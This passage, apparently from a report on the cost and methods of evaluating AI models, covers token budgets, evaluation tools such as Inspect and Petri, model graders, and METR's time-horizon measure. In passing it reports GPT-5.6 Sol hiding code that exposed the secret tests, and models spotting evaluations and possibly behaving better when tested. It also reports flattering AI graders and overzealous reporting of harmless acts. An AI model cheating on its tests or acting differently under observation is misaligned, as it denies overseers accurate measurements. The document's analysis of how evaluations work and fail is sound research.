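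Models sometimes score low for reasons other than budget. Most models in the PaperBench study stopped long before their 12 hours ended. When the researchers removed the option to finish early and changed the instructions, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. Tripling its time to 36 hours then raised the score only to 26.0%. In the hacking study, Claude Fable 5 scored zero because it refused all 117 attempts, and a larger budget would not have changed that.

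More spending can therefore correct an understated score only when the token limit stopped the model. Evaluators can check this by plotting the score against the tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is too low. If it has been flat for some time, the evaluator should look for another cause before spending more. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" using this principle. A flat curve is not conclusive, because a better scaffold might make it rise again.

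### Expensive to test, cheap to use later

Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, argues that a high score costing thousands of dollars to achieve will soon matter to ordinary users. Models often perform better when people spend more on running them, but the price of any given level of performance falls quickly. A new capability is therefore most expensive to test when the result would be most useful. Cottier estimates that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year. Without it, society may have little warning before the capability becomes widely affordable.

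Epoch AI, a research institute, tracked the price of reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and the yearly drop across all the scores ranged from ninefold to 900-fold. At the 40-fold rate, an attempt that costs $1,000 today would cost $25 in a year.

Those benchmarks mostly consist of questions and short programming problems, so prices for long agent tasks may fall more slowly. Epoch AI also cautions that the fastest declines were recent and may not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another estimate, in which prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.23-fold on another. Even at the slowest of these rates, the $1,000 attempt would cost about $30 after three years. Cottier's argument doesn't depend on the fastest declines, but the length of the warning depends on how quickly prices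 fall.

Evaluators who always test the newest model benefit little from falling prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, with no clear decline for the most advanced. Newer models can also make use of more tokens, which raises the cost of testing them.

### Whose budget to match

A safety evaluator has to decide whether to spend as much as a rich attacker would or as little as an ordinary user would. McFadyen and colleagues note that both are informative. Tests with high budgets show what a well-funded group could achieve, and cheaper tests show what many people could achieve.

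Reporting a low success rate can make a risk sound remote even though an attacker may need to succeed only once. Suppose an agent breaks into a system in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $10. Each success then costs $200 on average, and 60 independent attempts, costing $600, would give a 95% chance of at least one. This assumes that failed attempts don't alert the defenders, which may be false in an attack on a real company but is reasonable for someone practising on a private copy of its software.

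For decisions about releasing a model, the stronger case is for testing with the budget of the richest attacker who could plausibly use it for the harm in question. If Cottier is right, many more people will be able to afford the same attack during the model's lifetime or soon after. The ordinary user's budget is a better guide to how widespread misuse would be at first, and to whether a company can rely on an agent for everyday work. A curve of success against cost shows results at both budgets, whereas a single score covers at most one.

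Few evaluators could match a government's spending. Those with less money can still report their highest score as a lower bound and say whether it was still rising when the money ran out. AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Short testing periods also limit evaluations, because even a well-funded team may not have time for many long runs.

### When the test material is too expensive

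Sometimes the material for a test costs more than running it. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, was asked to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, explains in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that agents would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published, known as zero-days. EquiStamp would need to buy information about these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices.

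A single unpublished flaw would cost more than all 21,730 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and a benchmark of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the cost of running models on it. Published flaws are free, but models may have trained on them, as with other public test material. One AI company suggested to Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead. Evaluators would then not have to buy flaws, but they would not know beforehand which flaws existed, and the model would be probing systems whose owners had not agreed to a test.

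## Software, ready-made tasks and automatic scoring

A team that builds an evaluation from scratch has to write code to connect to the model, start a clean environment for each attempt, record what happens and score the result. Evaluators can avoid much of this work by starting with free software. Tests that fit the software then take much less work to add than tests that still need their own engineering. The extra work rarely makes a test impossible, and it matters most to evaluators with little time or money.

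### What three common tools make cheap

| Tool | What it automates | What it makes cheap | What remains awkward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Running models and agents in a sandbox, recording each step, scoring | Coding, hacking and other computer tasks, as well as sets of questions | Live speech, large groups of independent agents, months of use |
| Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit EleutherAI | Putting standard questions to a model in a fixed format, scoring | Comparing many models on knowledge and reasoning | Long agent tasks, open-ended conversation |
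| Petri, from Anthropic | Playing the users and tools in an invented scenario, judging the transcript | Exploring tendencies such as deception | Real tools, real users, lasting effects |

An Inspect test consists of a set of tasks, a method for attempting them and a scorer, and an evaluator can change one part without changing the others. In their study of token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI used one Inspect scaffold for five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. Inspect also supplied the code that summarised an attempt once its text passed 130,000 tokens. Sharing a scaffold ruled out different software as the cause of any differences between models.

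The EleutherAI harness suits shorter questions. For multiple choice, it can calculate the probability a model assigns to each answer and count the most probable one as the model's choice. This method is fast, but many commercial developers don't reveal these probabilities, so it works best with models that anyone can download.

Small choices in such software can change the results. In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored about 64% on the exam benchmark MMLU with the original code but 49% with the version of the harness it was using. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, whereas the harness compared the probabilities of the full answers. Another model, Falcon 40B, scored 56% with the original code and 53% with the harness, so which model ranked higher depended on the software.

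Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, can test a model using only a short description of a situation, such as an employee finding evidence of fraud. One model simulates the people and tools that the tested model encounters, and another judges the conversation. Anthropic tried 111 descriptions on 14 models. Some models tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets, as wrongdoing, and few people would have built a benchmark to look for this.

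A model invents everything in a Petri scenario, so the tested model may notice that the scenario isn't real. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) studied 19 tests of models' tendencies and 36 tests of their capabilities. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. If models behave better when they suspect a test, running hundreds more simulated scenarios won't correct the resulting error.

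Some tests remain difficult even when the software can run them. Inspect can send sound and video to models that accept them, but a test of a voice assistant also needs callers who interrupt and mumble, and somebody to judge whether the assistant responded well. Inspect can also run several agents together, but a simulated market with hundreds of agents may have no correct outcome for a program to check. Testing whether people come to depend on a chatbot would still require following real users for months.

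The scaffold available to an evaluator can also affect how agents rank. ShellBench tests agents on personal tasks involving emails, calendars and bills. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a scaffold called Pi but did worse in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. One Meta model scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. The choice of model generally mattered more than the scaffold, but the scaffold mattered more for stronger models.

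### Why evaluators prefer checkable answers

A program can mark an answer only if somebody can write a rule for what counts as right. McFadyen and colleagues used software tests for two coding benchmarks, reference solutions for mathematics and completed steps for a simulated network attack. Writing such rules can take a long time, but marking another attempt then takes almost no extra work, whereas a human reviewer has to start again with every attempt. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two methods. A program could run the tests on any attempt, but METR's staff reviewed only one randomly chosen attempt per task.

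Suppose engineers need ten hours to write tests for a task, while an expert needs one hour to review each attempt. Beyond ten attempts, the tests take less work. McFadyen and colleagues made 60 attempts at each task in their five main benchmarks, ten for each of six models. At these rates, writing the tests would take ten hours per task and expert review would take 60. Evaluators who repeat attempts to measure how reliable an agent is therefore have a reason to choose tasks that a program can mark.

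This preference excludes much ordinary work. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks, while real tasks often depend on other people and have goals that can change along the way. Colleagues may even disagree afterwards about whether somebody did the job well. Safety tests have a similar bias. Yu and colleagues found that most safety benchmarks rely on prompts written in advance and optimised for ease of measurement.

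Checkable tasks are also easier to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, so developers can use much more practice material when a program can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If so, evaluators do most of their measuring in the areas where models improve fastest, and readers who take those scores as a guide to work in general will be too optimistic.

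Company data suggests that the difference between benchmark estimates and performance at work could be large. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark tasks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Some of the difference comes from how people time the tasks, since an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR has in mind. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates would still be three to four times too long. The rest may be due to unclear goals and unreliable tools, which Naam tried to allow for in OpenAI's figure, or to differences in the kinds of work staff give to agents.

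A program that checks only the final result can also miss harm done along the way. On ShellBench, about 10% of the attempts that generally produced the correct result still broke at least one safety requirement. The benchmark caught these failures because it had separate safety criteria, which designers have to think of in advance.

Agents can also attack the marking program, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. In one task, the model's intermediate submission contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had previously tested with the same scaffold. Evaluators who save money on marking may therefore have to spend some of it on checking the records for cheating.

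### Using a model as the grader

A model can grade answers that are too varied for a simple program to score. McFadyen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, mark medical conversations against criteria that doctors had written for each case. The same model marked answers to Humanity's Last Exam, where it only had to check whether each answer matched the correct one. A grader can be much weaker than the model it marks if it is given the correct answer or clear criteria.

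Open-ended answers are harder to score automatically. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But model graders could favour longer answers, or whichever answer came first. Models have improved greatly since then, yet Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they still fell short of people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. Model graders are therefore least reliable on the questions that ordinary programs cannot score.

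Even an accurate grader can give a misleading rate when the behaviour is rare:

observed rate = true rate × share of real cases caught + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

A grader might catch 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones. If half of a model's answers are deceptive, the grader flags 47.5% of all answers, which is close enough to the true rate for most purposes. If only 2% are deceptive, it flags 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged answers are honest. People can correct this by reading the flagged answers, which are a small part of the total. To find out how many deceptive answers the grader missed, they also have to read a sample of the unflagged answers.

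Models may also learn to please graders. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user wants. This is his impression rather than a measurement, but the risk is plausible because a developer that trains a model against one AI grader and tests it with a similar one could miss the same faults both times.

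### Borrowed tasks

Reusing tasks saves even more work than reusing software, and researchers did it long before AI agents. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) used a public archive of machine-learning papers to study which datasets researchers relied on between 2015 and 2020. Within most research areas, papers concentrated on fewer datasets over time. Most papers also used datasets created for a different task, even though most areas had created more datasets than they had borrowed. More than half of all uses involved datasets from just 12 institutions. Language research was a partial exception to these patterns.

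A new dataset therefore doesn't help much if nobody adopts it. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) examined 3,765 benchmarks for *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* and likewise found that many were never widely used. Neither study covers the agent benchmarks of 2025 and 2026, and there seems to be no comparable count for them.

Security evaluators often borrow from capture-the-flag contests, in which organisers hide secret text, the flag, inside a deliberately flawed program. Anyone who produces the flag has almost certainly broken in, so scoring is easy. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built the *Cybench* benchmark from 40 tasks used in four contests. The fastest human teams had solved them in two minutes to nearly 25 hours, so the researchers had a measure of difficulty without recruiting anyone.

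Contest organisers need puzzles that are fair, solvable and short enough for the event. Competitors know that a flaw exists, and usually nobody is trying to stop them. They don't have to choose a victim, trick an employee or stay hidden for weeks. A high score is good evidence of technical skill but weaker evidence that a model could carry out a criminal attack from start to finish. AISI's simulated attack on a company network is closer to such an attack, but it is only one scenario, while AISI's capture-the-flag set has 71 tasks.

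Knowledge tests draw on existing exams. Students assembled MMLU from freely available questions, including practice material for medical licensing and graduate admissions. Of its 14,042 test questions, 1,534 are on professional law and 100 are on computer security, so law counts about 15 times as much in an average over all questions. The difference probably reflects the material the students could find rather than a view that law matters more.

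Writing new questions, as experts did for Humanity's Last Exam, avoids some of these accidents. But the exam's organisers still asked for questions with clear, easily verified answers.

Borrowing can also broaden what evaluators test. For its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including two based on public material. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which has an obvious numerical score. The other used a published dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Because other people had already rated the arguments, METR could test a kind of judgement that normally takes a lot of work to score. ShellBench drew on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents, so it could include messy details such as outdated information and a child who needs collecting from school.

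### Whether tools and topics spread together

In Fujimura's account of cancer research, a standardised package combined a theory with standard tools, and scientists who adopted the package also took on its research problems. The closest parallel in AI evaluation is Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which used the EleutherAI harness to rank thousands of models from 2023. Its first four benchmarks covered science questions, common sense, MMLU's exam questions and common misconceptions. Developers who wanted their models ranked had to accept the leaderboard's choice of subjects as well as its software.

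Hugging Face's leaderboard, rather than the harness, made developers care about those particular subjects. The harness already offered many other tests, and Hugging Face kept using it in 2024 when it replaced the leaderboard's benchmarks with harder ones. The leaderboard closed in 2025.

Inspect is even less like a package. AISI concentrates on serious risks such as hacking, yet McFadyen and colleagues used Inspect to run other organisations' tests of medicine and mathematics. Inspect is more like the laboratory equipment in Fujimura's history than the theory scientists used to choose which genes to study.

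Petri comes closer, since its ready-made scenarios and judging criteria reflect ideas about what a badly behaved model would do. Someone who uses them unchanged adopts Anthropic's list of concerns, although users can also write their own scenarios and criteria. No study seems to have compared what evaluators tested before and after they adopted any of these tools. So there is evidence that the tools make some tests cheaper, but not that they have changed what evaluators as a whole choose to study.

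### Getting AI to write the tests

If evaluators are short of ready-made tests, AI could help by writing more. Yu and colleagues recommend programs that turn existing prompts into more complex variants. These variants help evaluators check whether a safeguard depends on particular wording, but evaluators still start from a risk that somebody has already identified.

Models can also write new questions. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) had language models generate 154 datasets for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. The researchers found, for example, that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. Using models to write the questions let the researchers cover many more topics, but many of the questions still asked for a yes or no, the easiest format to score.

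Building a realistic environment for an agent is more difficult. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. According to the fuller breakdown in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training but only 29% at building environments for training and evaluating models. These figures depend on which tasks staff chose to delegate, and an agent that fails to finish an environment may still save an engineer some work.

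In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR asked models to devise new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

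These statements seem to conflict, and Newsroom America does not explain what the bar was. Both could be true if a design can be competent enough to pass but not one METR would want to run. If so, models improved quickly in a year but could not yet replace the people who decide what is worth testing.

More AI-written designs would also take more time to review. If an experienced engineer needed an hour to compare two evaluation plans and their code, comparing 100 pairs would take 100 hours, even if a model had produced all 200 plans overnight.

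## A worked case: METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon depends on paid programmers, automatic scoring, computing power and staff who check for cheating, so a shortage of any of these can affect the result. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies compete for higher scores on it, and investors study METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is slowing. METR has only about 30 people. It is funded mainly by private philanthropies and gets free computing credits from the major AI companies.

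### From tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long an agent can work by itself, and agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

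METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

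The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the human time, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

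Suppose an agent attempts 36 tasks once each, with these invented results:

| Human time | Tasks | Solved | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 8 | 8 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 9 | 6 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 9 | 3 | 1 to 2 |
| 16 hours | 9 | 1 | 1 to 8 |

The odds of success halve each time the time a human needs doubles. With *t* in hours, α and β are both 1, so the 50% horizon is 2^1, or two hours. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which the curve reaches at 30 minutes. In the original paper's real data, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

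A few results on the longest tasks can change these figures greatly. If the agent solved five of the nine 16-hour tasks instead of one, and nothing else changed, its 50% horizon would rise to about 6.4 hours. But its 80% horizon would fall to about 15 minutes because the fitted curve would be flatter, even though the agent did no worse on any task. A METR researcher acknowledges in a post on the method's limits that progress on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon in this way.

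An agent with a two-hour horizon can have a success rate far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always solved around a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Choices that kept the test affordable

The same researcher writes that the team did "the least work we could" to get a sufficiently robust result, because building tasks and timing people were both very expensive. This was reasonable because the paper's main purpose was to estimate a trend. The longest tasks were roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so random errors in the human times had little effect on the estimate that the time horizon doubles about every seven months.

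METR mostly uses self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It says it does this to be fair to both people and agents, but such tasks also let contractors start without first learning an employer's code. Someone who already knew the code would work faster, so METR thinks its human times are probably too long for experts doing familiar work.

Every task is also scored automatically. METR says, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that automatic scoring restricts the form of solutions and tends to reduce the need for value judgements. None of the tasks involves working or competing with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource.

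METR saves money by including few tasks that punish a single mistake, because only successful attempts count towards the human time. If half of all attempts at an eight-hour task fail, getting four successful ones takes about eight attempts, or up to 64 paid hours instead of 32.

Staff time limits how many models METR can test. The roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day, but testing usually takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people review attempts that may involve cheating. METR says it has limited capacity and may skip releases. When it last updated its list of results in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon.

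### Why there is no 99% horizon

A 50% success rate is far too low for much real work. According to METR's researcher, some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds more than 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. The logistic curve gives a 99% horizon for any agent, but the figure may mean very little. In the invented example, it would be 73 seconds, far below the 15 minutes a person needs for the shortest task.

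The researcher estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length band. A simple calculation gives a similar number. An agent with 99% reliability has about a 5% chance of passing all of 300 independent tasks (0.99^300), so a perfect result would be fairly strong evidence that an agent's reliability exceeds 99%. Even 300 may not be enough, since an agent with 99.5% reliability would pass them all only 22% of the time.

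The tasks also have to be varied, because a narrow set might not include the kind of problem that defeats the agent in real use. Running the same tasks more often would not solve this. The share of faulty tasks also has to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every agent's 99% horizon as zero. That standard is hard to meet, given how many faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

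### Running out of long tasks

The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The extra tasks made the results for strong models more precise. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed from about 2–21 hours to 3–12 hours.

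However, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks. It used estimates for the rest, and some of them may be poor. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's original data gave 18 hours for the easy version of one task and ten for the hard version.

Changing the tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131, mainly because older models scored lower on the new suite and recent ones scored higher. The two estimates use slightly different sets of models, but METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty.

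Even the hardest tasks in the larger suite were soon too easy. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval that Lee reports ran from five to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, says the model solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR needs tasks that an agent usually fails in order to find an upper limit, and it had few left.

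With so few informative tasks, the results depend more on the method of analysis. When METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by as much as 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR used the same method for GPT-5.6 Sol and got two very different results, depending on how it counted cheating.

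### The November 2026 update

On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR added tasks it estimated would take people far longer than the originals, along with more open-ended work. METR thus relied at least partly on estimates of difficulty. Staff had earlier said they were looking into using AI judges to estimate how long tasks take, which would avoid the cost of timing people.

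Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) cites these figures from The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The doubling time is about half the seven months in the original paper. Progress has probably sped up, since METR had already found faster growth in models released after 2023, but some of the difference could come from the new tasks.

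Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement, such as the argument scoring and evaluation design described earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The chart can therefore track rapid progress on checkable work for years while showing little about whether judgement is improving as quickly.

### Whether METR could buy more long tasks

In April 2026, critics argued that METR could easily fix its shortage of long tasks because it had the money to buy more. METR staff agreed that the shortage was a problem and said they were working on it, but replied that money was not the only difficulty. METR and Epoch AI had already built MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks. Its tasks were less representative than those in the existing suite, and models had partly mastered them before the set was finished.

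One researcher said that even the incomplete baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench, two of METR's main sources of tasks, had taken several researcher-years. The researcher expected the work to get exponentially harder as tasks grow longer. The results would also become less meaningful, because most tasks that take people more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained. At some point, maintaining the time horizon in its original form would no longer be worth the effort.

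The contractors' wages alone may be affordable. Timing four successful attempts at each of 30 week-long tasks would take about 4,800 hours and cost $480,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Month-long tasks, at METR's figure of 167 working hours, would take about 20,000 hours and cost $2 million. Failed attempts and the staff needed to design and check the tasks would add to both costs.

Time is a more serious limit than money. If horizons double every 3.6 months, agents will go from week-long tasks to month-long ones in a little over seven months. In that time METR would have to design the month-long tasks, test them, recruit people who can do them, and wait at least a month for each person to finish. With more money, METR could pay people to work on many tasks in parallel, but each attempt would still take just as long.

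### How far the human times can be trusted

METR's analysis treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included, and the confidence intervals for horizons became 14% wider. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a failure after many hours suggests that the task takes longer than the successful times imply. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

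The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time were overestimated by a factor of two, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, for instance, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent models would look weaker. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

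Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem, which better timing would not solve. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are almost as easy for AI as tasks that take two. Outside this range, longer tasks are steadily harder. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their analysis shows that equal distances on the chart don't always represent equal gains in ability, though they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

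*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR overstates the 80% horizon about tenfold by ignoring how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. It also argues that this error would change forecasts of when AI reaches a given horizon by at most about a year.

### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

The most damaging criticism is that these tasks make agents look better than they are at ordinary work. Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using the company data discussed earlier, and adds that the gap is growing. From June to October, the length of tasks that agents could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

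OpenAI reports that its agents succeed on 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, as mentioned earlier, and on 35% of those that take four to eight hours. At these rates, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks would be a few hours at most, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks. Much of this difference, too, could come from OpenAI's researchers knowing their own code. The agents were also improving on real work, since their success rate on the four-to-eight-hour tasks was only 13% in March.

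METR's own research supports part of the criticism. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. According to the post on the method's limits, they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived screens poorly.

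Measured time horizons can also understate what agents can do. The METR staff member who described Opus 4.6's results also notes that agents have completed some very well-specified projects, such as writing a web browser, that would take a person weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured horizons would suggest. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a job needs to know how clearly they can specify it as well as how long it would take a person.

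Training could make the test less representative over time. Developers also train models on checkable tasks, so METR's researcher thinks that avoiding inflated scores would require tasks more realistic than those used in training. *How to game the METR plot* adds that in 2025 only 14 tasks fell in the crucial range of one to four hours, and their topics were public. A developer could raise its models' measured time horizon by training on those topics, even unintentionally.

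### What more money would change

With more money, METR could make its measurement more precise by paying people to attempt the 26 long tasks in the January suite that had no measured times, and to repeat attempts at the others. It could also buy private tasks on unfamiliar topics, which would be harder for developers to train for. With more staff, it could test the models it skipped.

One of the easiest improvements would be for METR to release the data ErnestScribbler asked for. Reporting where the curve is flat would also take little work, since Nguyen and Fithian have already published a method.

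Money helps less when nobody has agreed what to measure. METR's researcher points out that a three-year horizon might mean doing a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or doing it all independently. METR had no tasks that involved repeated exchanges with a person, so it could not use its results to distinguish between the two. It could pay people to act as managers, but it would first have to decide how much help they may give and whether an agent that needed more had failed.

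## Specialist staff and studies with people

In September 2026, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR had raised substantial funds but was struggling to hire enough researchers. According to Business Standard, which relayed the interview, METR has about 35 staff and its highest advertised salary is $503,000. METR has since secured commitments of around $71 million over six months. Spent only on salaries, that would pay about 140 people the top salary for a year, four times as many as METR employs.

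### Pay and computing power at public bodies

AI companies want the same specialists, and government bodies have less to offer them. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) compare base pay for technical staff, converted to US dollars:

| Employer | Base pay for technical roles |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | $126,000–$175,000 |
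| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–$422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

The company figures come from websites where employees report their own salaries, and exclude shares, which can be worth a great deal. The comparison also does not adjust for differences in tax and allowances. Even so, the AI Office's best-paid technical specialists earn less than the lowest figure for AISI.

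The AI Office pays lawyers about as much as AISI does, and it pays policy staff more. Its range is the same $52,000 to $109,000, while AISI pays $58,000 to $101,000 for legal roles and $49,000 to $74,000 for policy roles. If pay decides whom each body can hire, the AI Office may find it easier to check a developer's paperwork than to test the developer's model.

The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, close to its target of 140, but they were spread across six units, some of which promote AI rather than regulate it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. Pay makes hiring difficult, but Gardhouse and colleagues also mention slow recruitment and pressure to balance the number of staff from each member state.

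The two bodies also differ in computing power. AISI has priority access to Britain's national supercomputers, while the EU's AI Act doesn't explain how the AI Office should get the computing power it needs. Renting from a commercial cloud company could be a security risk when a test uses sensitive data or puts a powerful model under stress.

### Whether skills affect what a team studies

A team with too few people will test less, but it is harder to show that its staff's skills affect which topics it chooses. The cancer laboratory Fujimura studied changed its research question after a student learned a new technique. There seems to be no similar study of an AI evaluation team before and after it hired, say, its first virologist or psychologist. Comparing existing teams doesn't settle the question. METR employs many engineers and focuses on risks from AI agents, but it may have hired the engineers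 because it had already chosen that topic.

The most relevant evidence is a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, which Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) report in *Studying People to Study AI*. Of these, 32 described their main area as technical, 26 as sociotechnical (the study of AI and society together), 25 as governance and 10 as normative, which includes ethics. Respondents rated several risks, including the erosion of people's skills, biased decisions and human extinction. They also rated how useful different methods would be for studying each risk, including methods that involve people and methods that don't, such as automated benchmarks.

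The groups largely agreed on how serious the risks were but differed over methods. For a serious risk that already exists, sociotechnical researchers rated studies with people 0.74 points more useful than the alternatives. The margin was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers. It also shrank for everyone when the risk was less serious or was in the future. These estimates suggest that technical researchers would slightly prefer methods without people for a minor future risk.

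Technical researchers also rated uncertainty about methods as a greater barrier to studying people than sociotechnical researchers did, at 1.9 compared with 0.87 on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

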